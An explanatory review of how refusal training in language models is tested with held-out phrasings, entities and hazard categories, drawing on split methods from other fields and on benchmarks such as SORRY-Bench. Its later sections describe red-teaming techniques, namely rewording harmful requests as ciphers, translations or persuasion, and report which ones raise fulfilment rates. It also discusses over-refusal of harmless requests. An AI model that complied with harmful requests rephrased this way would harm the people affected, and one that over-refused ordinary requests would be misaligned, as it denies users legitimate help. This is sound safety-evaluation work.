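# Held-out phrasings, entities and hazard categories in tests of AI refusal

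## What does it mean to hold out a phrasing, an entity or a hazard category?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help with some dangerous tasks, so developers train them to refuse certain requests and test before release whether the training worked. Such a test is informative only if it includes requests that were not in the training data. To hold something out is to keep it out of the training data so that the test can use it. A request with a held-out phrasing asks a familiar question about a familiar danger in new words. A request with a held-out entity asks about a dangerous thing that never came up in training, and one from a held-out hazard category asks about a whole kind of harm that training left out.

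The meaning of a good score depends on whether the test holds out phrasings, entities or hazard categories. A model may refuse because it has learned what makes a request dangerous, or because the request contains a name or phrase that went with refusal in training. Both lead to refusal on requests close to the training data, but a model that relies on names and phrases may comply when someone asks about a hazard that nobody thought to list.

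### Safety training and the refusal rate

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, much of it from the public internet. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant with particular habits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the model's training in this order. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model which requests to refuse.

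In its plainest form, safety training consists of example requests with the responses the developer wants. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write down the quantity that such training tries to make small. In words, it is:

loss = α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless request, helpful answer)

Here ℓ measures how far the model is from producing the wanted response, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the harmful examples relative to the harmless ones. The developer decides which requests are harmful and which are harmless. Any rule that sorts them correctly will lower the loss, whether or not it reflects the developer's reasons.

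The safety datasets in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) contain two harmless requests for every harmful one. Each harmful request gets one of 20 stock refusals, such as "I must decline that request," chosen at random so that the model does not fixate on one wording. Varying the refusals does not widen the range of hazards in the requests.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used to treat refusal as a yes-or-no decision about the user's request, and how it changed this for GPT-5. The newer method scores the model's answer for safety and for helpfulness, each between 0 and 1, and multiplies the two scores. An unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, while a safe partial answer can still score well. Every prompt also has a safety category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, with its own written specification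 of what is allowed, so the hazard category can determine which rules the model is trained to follow.

The basic measurement is the refusal rate, the share of test requests that a model refuses. A high rate is good on harmful requests and bad on harmless ones, where it is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which sounds violent but is an ordinary request about stopping a computer program.

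Counting refusals takes some judgement. Xue and colleagues search responses for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a second language model to label each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and counts both kinds of refusal. Developers who allow safe partial answers need another measure for harmful requests, since a response can be harmless without being a refusal. The main figure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a "safe completion rate". Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate", which was 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, with an over-refusal rate of 0%.

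Neither number means much alone. For example, a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on the harmful ones. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) notes that when attacks on a model rarely succeed, the model may be telling harmful requests from harmless ones or may just have become reluctant to answer anything.

### Why a random split is not enough

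A standard defence against memorization in machine learning is to divide the data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) note in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that this was the usual practice in language research for decades, and that it required only that the training and test data be different.

That constraint is very weak for refusal. Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful requests about 50 substances, 20 for each, and gives every request a one-in-five chance of going into the test set. A substance is new to the model at test time only if all 20 of its requests land there, and the chance of that is about one in a hundred trillion. In practice, every substance in the test set will also be in the training data. A random split therefore tests whether the model refuses new requests about substances it was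 trained on.

The alternative is to divide the data deliberately. Hupkes and colleagues describe a general method, which is to choose a property of the data and assign each item to training or testing according to that property. In a refusal test, the property can be the phrasing, the entity or the hazard category. These are easier to define if we first break a request into its parts.

### The parts of a request

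*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds its test prompts from templates with an empty slot, such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" The entity is what the request is about, and it fills the slot. In dangerous requests it may be a substance, an organism, a device or a piece of software. The requested action is what the user wants done, here finding a phone number. The phrasing is the wording and grammatical form, which can change while the entity and the action stay the same. A model may have good reason to refuse if the target is a private individual, but the request is harmless if the target is the town library, even though the rest of the prompt is identical.

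A safety policy assigns the hazard category, which is not stated in the sentence, based on both the entity and the action. A request involving the same software might fall under fraud if the user wants to empty bank accounts with it and under harassment if the user wants to flood somebody's inbox.

Write *e* for the entity of a request, *p* for its phrasing and *c* for its category, and let *E*, *P* and *C* stand for all the hazardous entities, phrasings and categories in the safety training data. The three splits are then:

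- Paraphrase split: *p* is not in *P*, but *e* is in *E*. The wording is new and the danger is old.
- Entity split: *e* is not in *E* under any name. Its category normally is in *C*, so that a new substance, say, joins a class of substances the model has already learned to refuse.
- Category split: *c* is not in *C*. The model has had no safety training on this kind of harm.

A held-out entity must be absent from training under any name, because a model trained on one name may well recognise the others. A category split nearly always changes the entities too, since a new kind of harm tends to come with its own tools and materials. A model that does badly on a category split may have trouble with the category or just with the unfamiliar entities, and the only way to tell which is to compare its results with those on an entity split.

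Developers already use some held-out prompts. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), half the prompts came from an attacking program that had supplied no training data. This splits the prompts by author. It is closest to a paraphrase split, because a new attacker brings new ways of asking, but it may or may not also bring new entities.

### Four idealised refusers

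Imagine four models, each of which follows one simple rule and can only refuse or answer.

- The prompt memorizer refuses if the request is word for word one that it learned to refuse.
- The blocklist refuser refuses if *e* is in *E*. It pays no attention to the rest of the sentence.
- The template-cue refuser refuses if the request has a form that went with refusal in training. It pays no attention to the entity.
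- The concept refuser refuses if carrying out the requested action with *e* would do serious harm.

Safety training can naturally produce the template-cue refuser, though it may seem the least likely of the four. Xue and colleagues discuss a harmful training request that begins "Can you help me" and asks for help creating a video for a deceptive purpose. Training links refusal to the whole sentence, including the polite opening and the innocent task of creating a video. Either of these can then trigger refusals of harmless requests.

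These rules fit into a ranking from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The lowest rules do badly even on the training data. Next are rules that work on the training data but fail on new data of the same sort, as the prompt memorizer does. Above them are shortcuts, which work on new data of the same sort but fail once the data changes in a systematic way. In the paper's example, a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons learned the position of each shape instead, because each appeared only in certain corners of the training pictures. Test pictures with the same arrangement could not reveal the fault, which showed only when the shapes were moved. The blocklist and the template cue are shortcuts, and the hazard concept is the rule the developer intended, at the top of the ranking.

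The developer gives all four the same training, teaching them to refuse "How do I make A?" and "How do I make B?", where A and B are hazardous entities from one category. C is another hazardous entity from that category, D is one from a category that training left out, and H is harmless.

| Test request | What is new | Prompt memorizer | Blocklist | Template cue | Hazard concept | Correct response |
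|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make A? | nothing | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuse |
| What are the steps in producing A? | phrasing | answers | refuses | answers | refuses | refuse |
| How do I make C? | entity | answers | answers | refuses | refuses | refuse |
| What are the steps in producing C? | phrasing and entity | answers | answers | answers | refuses | refuse |
| How do I make D? | category and entity | answers | answers | refuses | refuses, if the concept covers this harm | refuse |
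| How do I make H? | harmless entity | answers | answers | refuses | answers | answer |

All four rules fit the training request perfectly, so the training data cannot show which one a model has learned. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) argues that, for learning systems generally, data never fully determines what a system will do with new cases, so a researcher has to test it on cases where the candidate rules give different results.

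The paraphrase split is such a test for some pairs of rules. It detects the prompt memorizer and, here, the template-cue refuser. It cannot separate the blocklist refuser from the concept refuser, because A is both on the list and dangerous, so both refuse however the user words the question. To separate them, a test needs either a harmless question about A, such as when it was discovered, which the blocklist refuser rejects and the concept refuser answers, or a hazardous entity that is not on the list.

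The entity split includes the unlisted entity C, and the blocklist refuser fails on it. The template-cue refuser passes, but only because it refuses any entity in that template. If the test contains only hazardous entities, it scores as well as the concept refuser. Putting the harmless entity H in the same template separates the two, because only the template-cue refuser refuses it. An entity split without harmless entities therefore shows that a model is not relying on a blocklist alone, but leaves open whether its refusal depends on what C is used for.

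A tester who skips H and changes the phrasing and the entity together runs into two problems, even though only the concept refuser gets "What are the steps in producing C?" right. If a model fails on this request, the tester can't tell whether the phrasing or the entity caused the failure. A real template cue may also be broader than one sentence. If a model has come to refuse anything that sounds like a request for instructions, the new wording still contains the cue, and the model passes without a concept.

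The category split also tests how broad the concept is. A model might understand what makes a substance poisonous and refuse every new poison, but have learned nothing that applies to fraud. It would do well on the entity split and fail on D. In the toy example, the template-cue refuser again gets D right just by reacting to the template, so a category split needs its own harmless requests.

### Unseen is not the same as unknown

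The toy example assumes that the model knows what C is. It usually does, because pretraining text includes encyclopaedias, news reports and textbooks, and most named hazards appear somewhere in them. An entity can thus be absent from safety training while the model knows it well from pretraining. Hupkes and colleagues draw this distinction more generally by asking whether test data differ from the pretraining data, from the data of the later training stage, or from both. In an entity split for refusal, the relevant difference is from the later stage's data.

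Refusal training changes only a model's behaviour and leaves the hazardous knowledge in its weights. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) contrasts it with unlearning, a family of methods that edit the weights until that knowledge is gone. An unseen entity can therefore be a real danger, because the model may be able to give useful help with C and no example taught it to refuse.

An entity the model does not know is different from a held-out one and makes a poor test item. The concept refuser has to know what C does to judge the request, so if it is given an unfamiliar name and no description, its failure to refuse would be little evidence about its concept. The model may also decline simply because it does not know the answer. Son and colleagues study this kind of refusal alongside safety refusals. In their prompts, a made-up target should lead to a refusal for lack of knowledge and a real, sensitive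 target to a safety refusal, but the responses look similar. A tester who counts phrases like "I can't help with that" could therefore mistake a lack of knowledge for a safety refusal.

So an entity split needs entities that appear in pretraining but not in safety training. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1, so a substance first described after that month would be missing from its training data altogether and would not suit the split unless the prompt explained it. For older entities, a tester can ask the model a harmless question to check whether it can identify them.

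### A question of degree

No real model is likely to follow just one of the four rules. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), on child safety, concludes that models' safety reasoning may rest "in part" on associations with words in the prompt. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which examines requests from people defending computer systems, keywords hardly predict which requests a model will refuse, while closeness in meaning predicts it fairly well. The models seem to refuse attackers and defenders alike on topics near known dangers, which fits neither a blocklist nor a hazard concept. Dasgupta and colleagues likewise place following a rule and comparing with remembered examples on a continuum, depending on how many features of a case the learner considers.

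A model that relies on a mixture of cues can pass both the paraphrase split and the entity split, yet answer a harmful request when the entity and the phrasing are both new. Suppose a model adds 0.5 points if the entity is on its list, 0.3 if the phrasing contains a familiar cue and 0.4 if it classifies the request as harmful, and refuses when the total is above 0.6. It refuses a reworded question about A, which scores 0.9, and a question about the new entity C in the old template, which scores 0.7. It correctly answers a question about the harmless entity H in that template, which scores 0.3. Passing both splits, including the harmless check, suggests that the model has a hazard concept. It does, but the concept is too weak to produce a refusal without points from the list or the cue, so the model answers a question about C in new words, which scores 0.4.

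## What have other fields learned from changing how test data is split?

In several fields, models with excellent test scores did much worse when researchers split the same data differently. Most of the studies below date from 2015 to 2020, and their models were far weaker than today's. But the splitting methods are still useful, and most have a counterpart in tests of refusal.

### Category words that give the answer away

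A hypernym is a word for a broader category, as "animal" is for "dog". In the mid-2010s researchers trained classifiers to recognise such pairs. A classifier received two words, each represented by a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word in text, and predicted whether the second was a hypernym of the first.

Omer Levy and colleagues (2015) found that these classifiers mostly ignored the relation between the two words, a fault they called lexical memorization. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), all marked as correct. The classifier may learn only that "animal" is often the right second word, and will then accept any new pair that ends in "animal". Trained models made exactly this error on *HyperLex* (2016), a dataset for rating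 how far one thing is a type of another, when they gave high scores to (plant, animal).

A random split can't reveal the problem, because "animal" appears in both the training and the test pairs. Levy and colleagues proposed a lexical split, in which no word appears in both sets. This shrinks the dataset, since a pair with one word in each set fits in neither and must be discarded. The lexical split in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* contains 28,295 pairs, 20,335 of them for training.

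The entity split is the counterpart for refusal, since a blocklist refuser treats the name of a substance as these classifiers treated "animal".

Separating the words does not fully solve the problem. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) reports that trained classifiers could cope with words they had never seen, and suggests this was because words with similar uses have similar lists of numbers. A classifier that has learned to accept "device" may therefore accept "appliance" without comparing it to the other word in the pair. The researchers then added false pairs that matched a real category word with the wrong member, similar to (apple, animal). The best classifier's average precision, which measures how well it ranks true pairs above false ones, fell from 0.995 to 0.575. Like the harmless entity H in the toy example of refusal, the false pairs made it possible to detect a model that was right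 for the wrong reason.

### Molecules with a common core

Chemists have the same problem with near neighbours when they train models to predict, for example, whether a molecule will dissolve in water or bind to a certain protein. Their datasets tend to contain families of similar molecules, because a chemist who finds a promising molecule will make dozens of variants. A random split puts some variants in the training set and others in the test set.

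A scaffold split puts all molecules with the same scaffold into the same set. Software finds a molecule's scaffold by removing everything except its rings and the chains that connect them. Caffeine and theobromine, a stimulant in chocolate, differ only by one small side group. They have the same scaffold, so a model cannot be trained on one and tested on the other.

Two different scaffolds can still be very similar. Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2024), in *Scaffold Splits Overestimate Virtual Screening Performance*, compared scaffold splits with splits that group molecules by overall similarity. They used 60 datasets, each with tens of thousands of molecules tested on a cancer cell line. All three types of model they tried did much worse when the split separated similar molecules more thoroughly.

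A tester who splits refusal data by entity has the same choice about how closely a test entity may resemble one from training. If the model has learned to refuse requests about nine members of a class of substances, refusing the tenth shows some generalization, but not much. The tester can hold out the whole class for a harder test that stays within one hazard category.

### New questions, old queries

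The closest precedent for separating phrasing from content comes from text-to-SQL, the task of turning an English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. People can ask for the same information in many ways, so one query can answer many questions. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) examined how this affected test scores. In Advising, their new dataset of students' questions about university courses, 4,570 questions correspond to 211 distinct queries.

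Researchers usually divided the data by question. Each test question was new, but the model had often trained on a differently worded question whose query was the same except for the names. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues proposed a query split instead. They replaced the names in each query with placeholders, so that asking which states border Texas and which border Massachusetts counted as one query. They then randomly assigned each query, with all its questions, to training, development or testing.

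They also built a baseline that cannot produce a new kind of query. It picks a query template from the training data and fills in names from the question. The table compares its accuracy with that of a neural network that can copy words from the question into its output.

| Dataset | Baseline, question split | Baseline, query split | Network, question split | Network, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
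| Advising | 80% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| ATIS (flight bookings) | 46% | 0% | 51% | 32% |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 57% | 0% | 71% | 20% |
| Restaurants | 95% | 0% | 100% | 4% |
| Scholar (publications) | 52% | 0% | 59% | 5% |
| Academic (publications) | 0% | 0% | 81% | 74% |

On the question split, the baseline nearly matches the network on most of the first five datasets and beats it on Advising, so a high score on that split is not evidence that a system can write a new query. The network's mistakes on the query split support this conclusion. For 675 of the 705 Advising test questions, it produced a query that, apart from the names, belonged to another question in the dataset.

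The Academic dataset is the exception. It has 196 questions for 185 queries, so splitting by question gives much the same result as splitting by query. The two splits differ much only when the data contains many wordings of the same content, as refusal datasets often do.

The question split corresponds to the paraphrase split, and the query split corresponds to holding out content. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes a later, stricter database split, in which the model never trains on the databases used in the test. This is similar to holding out a whole hazard category.

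The strictness of a query split depends on what counts as the same query. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues repeated the comparison with another notation, logical form, and found that the choice of split made little difference. They noticed that logical form stays closer to the English wording. For example, "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have the same SQL query but different logical forms. A split by logical form could therefore put one in training and the other in the test, so a rewording would count as new content.

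### Sorting a test by what training covered

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, kept the existing splits and sorted the test questions by their overlap with the training data. They studied three datasets of factual questions that earlier researchers had divided at random. None had exact duplicates across training and test. But in Natural Questions, which consists of real search-engine queries, annotators found that 32.5% of a sample of 1,000 test questions were rewordings of a training question. Most differed by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". The answers to 63.6% of all the dataset's test questions also occurred in the training data.

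The researchers then scored several systems separately on reworded questions, on new questions with familiar answers, and on questions with new answers. Some of their results for Natural Questions are below. Fusion-in-Decoder looks up 100 passages from Wikipedia before it answers. T5 and BART answer using only what they learned in training. The nearest-neighbour system finds the most similar training question and repeats its answer.

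| System | All questions | Reworded training question | New question, familiar answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| T5 (11 billion parameters) | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

A system that only looks up old answers scores slightly higher overall than BART, whose score alone would suggest moderate ability. The ranking also changes with the group of questions. T5 is the best of the four on reworded questions but far behind Fusion-in-Decoder on questions with new answers. If refusal behaves similarly, a developer who compares two models only on a paraphrase split could choose the one that handles new hazards worse.

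This method needs no retraining, but the groups may differ in more than novelty. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, are less likely to be in the new-answer group. So some of the drop may come from rare answers being harder. A refusal test has the same problem if the entities missing from safety training are also obscure.

### Old parts in new combinations

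The test items described so far contained new words, molecules, queries or answers. Research on compositional generalization tests whether a model can handle familiar parts in a new arrangement. For example, someone who learns an invented verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice".

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested this with SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands. A network has to translate each command into a series of actions, so that "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. The commands use only 13 words and the outputs only 6 actions. The researchers trained 180 versions of the recurrent networks then common in translation, and repeated each experiment with different splits:

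- With a random split, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right.
- When training stopped at 22 actions and the test commands required 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%.
- When training included "turn left" only as a command by itself, the best network got 90.3% of the longer commands containing it right.
- When training included "jump" only as a command by itself, the best score was 1.2%.

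The network had seen the action of turning left in many settings, because it also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". It had seen the jumping action only with the bare command "jump". Adding a few longer commands with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy to 38.3% with 8 of them and 88.4% with 32. The network could generalize, but it needed many examples where a person would need one.

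*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalization. Holding out examples by length or by single verb is also rather arbitrary. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), Keysers, Schärli and colleagues replaced such choices with a measurement that applies to any split.

They call the basic parts of an example atoms and the combinations of parts compounds. A good test should have the same mix of atoms as the training data but a very different mix of compounds. To measure both, they compare how frequent each item is in the two sets. If an item makes up a share *p* of the training data and *q* of the test data, then:

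divergence = 1 − Σ *p*^α · *q*^(1−α)

The sum runs over all atoms or all compounds. The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The exponent α is 0.5 for atoms, which treats training and test alike. For compounds, α is 0.1, so whether a compound occurs in training at all matters much more than how often it occurs.

A set of questions about films might use two verbs ("direct" and "produce") and two forms ("Who …?" and "Did this person …?"). Questions that differ only in the names of films or people count as the same type. The training data might have 50 questions of the type "Who directed this film?" and 50 of the type "Did this person produce this film?" The test would have 50 of the type "Who produced this film?" and 50 of the type "Did this person direct this film?"

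Each verb and each form makes up a quarter of the atoms in each set, so the atom divergence is 1 − 4 · (0.25^0.5 · 0.25^0.5) = 0. No pairing of verb and form occurs in both sets, so every term in the sum for compounds is zero and the compound divergence is 1.

Replacing one training question of each type with one of each test type keeps the atoms balanced, but each test pairing now makes up 1% of the training data. The compound divergence falls to 1 − 2 · (0.01^0.1 · 0.5^0.9), or about 0.32. With α = 0.5 it would still be about 0.86. Two examples in a hundred are enough to make this split much easier by the researchers' measure, which fits what happened when Lake and Baroni added a few commands with "jump".

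Keysers and colleagues applied the method to CFQ, a set of 239,357 computer-generated questions, mostly about films, that a model must turn into database queries. They looked for splits with as much compound divergence as possible while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Three types of network scored between 97% and 99% on a random split and between 14% and 19% on these splits. Across many splits, compound divergence explained over 80% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length explained at most 22%.

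The measure also showed that some older splits were mild. A split in the style of Finegan-Dollak and colleagues, which keeps each query pattern in one set, had a compound divergence of 0.008 on CFQ, against about 0.7 for the harder splits. Although the test patterns were new, nearly all the smaller combinations inside them had appeared in training. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) later adapted the method to data that was not computer-generated. Its version requires every atom to appear in training at least once, so that the model can learn which parts it may use.

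These studies give conflicting advice about tuning, the choice of a model's settings. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* recommends tuning on words that are absent from training, because tuning on familiar words favors settings that reward memorization. Keysers and colleagues recommend a random split for tuning, because tuning on data that resembles the test set leaks information about the test. The first approach is better for building a model that copes with a known kind of novelty, while the second gives a fairer estimate of how a model will cope with novelty that nobody planned for.

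### Have the gaps closed?

Researchers have largely closed the gaps on SCAN and CFQ with specialised methods. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many such methods score nearly perfectly on datasets of this kind. These methods either need extra training data made for the task or change the network drastically in ways that nobody has shown to work elsewhere.

Prompting can also close the gap. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Denny Zhou and colleagues (2022) had an OpenAI model break each SCAN command into shorter ones and translate those in turn. With 14 worked examples in the prompt, the model got at least 99% right on every split, including the split by length. It got 16% when the prompt only had it reason step by step, so the model evidently had an ability that it didn't show under every prompt.

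Ordinary fine-tuning gives mixed results. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They compared supervised training, where the model imitates correct outputs, with supervised training plus reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct outputs.

| Split | Best or typical early score | Small language models, supervised | With reinforcement learning |
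|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ, high compound divergence | 15–19% (2019) | 79–81% | 81–84% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90% (2017) | 69–78% | 71–79% |
| SCAN, longer sequences | 21% (2017) | 12–18% | 18–23% |

Most of the gap on CFQ has closed, but the length split is about as hard for these models as it was for the networks of 2017. The models seldom used the wrong actions. One model's outputs contained 98% of the required actions, but only 23% of its sequences were entirely right. Fu and Liu also found that in wrong answers on CFQ and another dataset, the supervised models tended to default to fragments that were common in training. Reinforcement learning weakened this tendency.

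The gap can reappear on new datasets. *CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) tested language models on generated questions, such as who is the spouse of one person and the parent of another, after the models had seen the simpler questions that make them up. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell from 0.45 to 0.26 to 0.09 as the test questions became less like the examples. Even when the prompt contained all the necessary parts, no model scored above 0.57 on the easiest set.

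These figures are not upper limits for the largest models of 2026, which are far more capable than the ones in these experiments. But a high score from those models on SCAN would be hard to interpret, because the dataset has been public since 2017 and its commands and answers may well be in their pretraining data. Factual questions have the same problem, since a model trained on much of the web may have already seen almost all the answers.

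The history of other fields suggests caution about fixed tests of refusal. A developer who knows which entities or phrasings a test holds out can find a training method that does well on them, and the score will then be a poor predictor of results on a new set.

### Where the three refusal splits belong

Hupkes and colleagues created the GenBench taxonomy, which provides a common vocabulary for such tests. They used it to classify 619 experiments from 449 papers along five axes: the motivation for the test, the type of generalization, the type of shift between the datasets, the source of that shift, and the stage of training at which it occurs.

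Refusal tests have two of the motivations in the taxonomy. One is practical, since a developer wants to know where the model is safe to use. The other, which the taxonomy calls intrinsic, is to find out whether the model has learned the task in the intended way. All three refusal splits concern the same stage, the difference between safety training data and test data. They differ mainly in the type of generalization and the usual source of the shift:

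| | Paraphrase split | Entity split | Category split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of generalization | robustness to wording | robustness to names as cues | generalization across domains |
| Usual source of the shift | someone rewrites known requests | a tester divides requests by entity | a tester divides requests by category |
| Closest earlier method | question split | lexical or scaffold split | database split |

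In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct output for any given input stays the same. Paraphrase and entity splits are covariate shifts as long as one policy governs both training and testing. In a label shift, the correct output for the same input changes. This can happen in a refusal test if the tester's policy is stricter or looser than the developer's. Hupkes and colleagues warn that when training and test labels contradict each other, it is unclear what good generalization would be.

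They also use the label "assumed shift" for tests whose designers believe the test data is new but have not checked, often because the training data is not public. Outside researchers' tests of refusal in commercial models usually fall into this category.

### Where the parallel with refusal fails

A grammar gives every SCAN command exactly one correct action sequence, but what a model should refuse is partly a policy decision. One company may let its model explain how a common type of lock fails, while another may not, and both choices are defensible. If a model answers a request from a held-out category, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have followed a defensible policy that differs from the tester's. A model cannot learn a particular company's policy on that category from more training on other categories. A category split is therefore fairest with requests that almost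 any policy would treat the same way.

A refusal test is also much easier to pass by accident. A SCAN network has to produce a whole sequence, so it will almost never get one right by chance, whereas a model that refuses everything will pass on every harmful request. Refusal is closer to the yes-or-no judgement about hypernyms, where only the deliberately false pairs revealed the problem.

In a refusal test, the correct response can also depend on the name, as with the private individual and the town library. In text-to-SQL, Texas and Massachusetts are interchangeable, and a system only has to copy the right one into its query.

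The biggest difference is that a compositional test holds out combinations, while an entity split holds out parts. Under the standard condition for a compositional test, as Fu and Liu state it, training and test share no combinations, but every part in the test must have appeared in training. An entity split is designed to break the second requirement. A true counterpart to SCAN would train a model to refuse requests to make A and requests to buy B, and then test a request to buy A. Both the entity and the action would be familiar from training, and a model that refused by matching entities against a blocklist would pass.

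A network trained only on SCAN could not learn what "jump" means if the word never appeared in its training data. Unlike language models, the original SCAN networks had no pretraining, so their failure with "jump" is weak evidence about how a language model will treat a substance missing from its safety training.

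## What does a test with new phrasings of known hazards show?

If a model refuses a request from its safety training but answers the same request in new words, its refusal depended at least partly on the wording. A pass is harder to interpret, because a model that only checks requests against a blocklist of known hazards would also pass.

### How testers make new phrasings

The most direct way to get newly worded requests is to have people write them. For *SORRY-Bench*, a public test of refusal, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) had nine graduate students and researchers collect 440 potentially unsafe requests, some adapted from older datasets and some new. They phrased every request as an instruction so that they could vary the phrasing separately. They used GPT-4 to rewrite each request in 11 other styles, Google Translate to translate it into five languages, and fixed rules to convert it into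 four codes and ciphers.

A model that rewrites requests can easily change their meaning by accident. Xie and colleagues do not describe a separate check for this, but they judge each response against the original request. If a rewritten request has become harmless, a helpful reply to it will probably not help with the original, so it counts as a refusal. Bad rewrites can therefore make the tested model look safer than it is.

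Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, check the rewrites themselves. They started with 2,000 prompts that are harmless but sound risky, and generated five variants of each. A variant had to meet three conditions:

- Its meaning had to be close enough to the original, with a similarity of at least 0.60 between numerical representations of the two sentences.
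- Its wording had to differ by more than a cosmetic edit, with a character overlap of at most 0.90.
- Its risk score, which combines three automatic classifiers, had to be between 0.30 and 0.70, so that it stayed borderline.

The first condition is too loose for a paraphrase split. Sentence similarity partly reflects the topic, so "How do I store bleach?" and "How do I store ammonia?" might well pass as paraphrases even though they name different entities. A tester also needs to confirm that the entity and the requested action are the same. Even then, a rewrite may replace a common name with a technical one, or write a molecule in a different notation. The test then partly measures whether the model knows that the two are equivalent.

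*Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment* (2026) compares versions of a safety test for AI agents that three different models had rewritten. The test's difficulty varied with the rewriting model, but the ranking of the tested models stayed much the same. Paraphrases written by models are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often any one of them will fail.

### Twenty versions of each request

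SORRY-Bench has ten requests in each of 44 categories, which range from harassment and fraud to legal advice. Each request has 20 reworded variants, for a total of 8,800. The main measure is the fulfilment rate, the share of requests for which the response gives substantial help. The table lists the smallest and largest changes in this rate that Xie and colleagues found across eight models, in percentage points.

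| Type of variant | Number of variants | Change in fulfilment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing styles, such as questions, slang and misspellings | 6 | −13 to +30 |
| Persuasion | 5 | 0 to +67 |
| Other languages | 5 | −58 to +60 |
| Codes and ciphers | 4 | −68 to +16 |

New phrasing does not always weaken refusal. Six of the eight models fulfilled slightly fewer requests when GPT-4 turned the instructions into questions. Another writing style raised the fulfillment rate for all eight by 8 to 19 percentage points.

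Most of the large falls occurred because the models understood the requests poorly rather than because they became more cautious. Mistral 7B, a small open model, fulfilled 67% of the plain requests but none in three of the four codes. It could not make sense of the coded text, and Xie and colleagues count nonsensical answers as refusals. Three older models similarly fulfilled far fewer requests in languages they handled badly. GPT-4o handled all five languages, and its rate changed by at most 4 percentage points in each. A tester can separate caution from incomprehension by including harmless requests in the same language or code and checking whether the model answers them properly.

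These models date from 2024 or earlier. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran SORRY-Bench on newer models. Three commercial models gave unsafe answers to 3.4–5.5% of the requests. GPT-4o had fulfilled 30% in 2024, but the two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

Small open models were still very sensitive to wording. Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those rewritten in the style that affected it most. Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters fulfilled 93–95% of requests in the worst style, or 98–99% when they reasoned before answering. VibeThinker-3B, which was trained for reasoning, reached 58.8%. Latif and colleagues caution that these are the worst results out of 20 styles, not estimates of how often a model fails in everyday use. The results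 are also weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

### The same request as a different task

A tester can also keep the harmful request and change what the model has to do with it. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) presents each of 1,442 harmful requests, covering six types of harm, in three main formats. The model responds to the request in the first format, chooses the better of a refusal and a harmful response in the second, and labels a response as safe or unsafe in the third. The table gives failure rates, meaning harmful responses in the first format and wrong or missing answers in the other two.

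| Model | Open response | Multiple choice | Safety judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0% | 6.5% | 15.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0% | 20.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.4% | 31.6% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1% | 66.1% | 43.0% |

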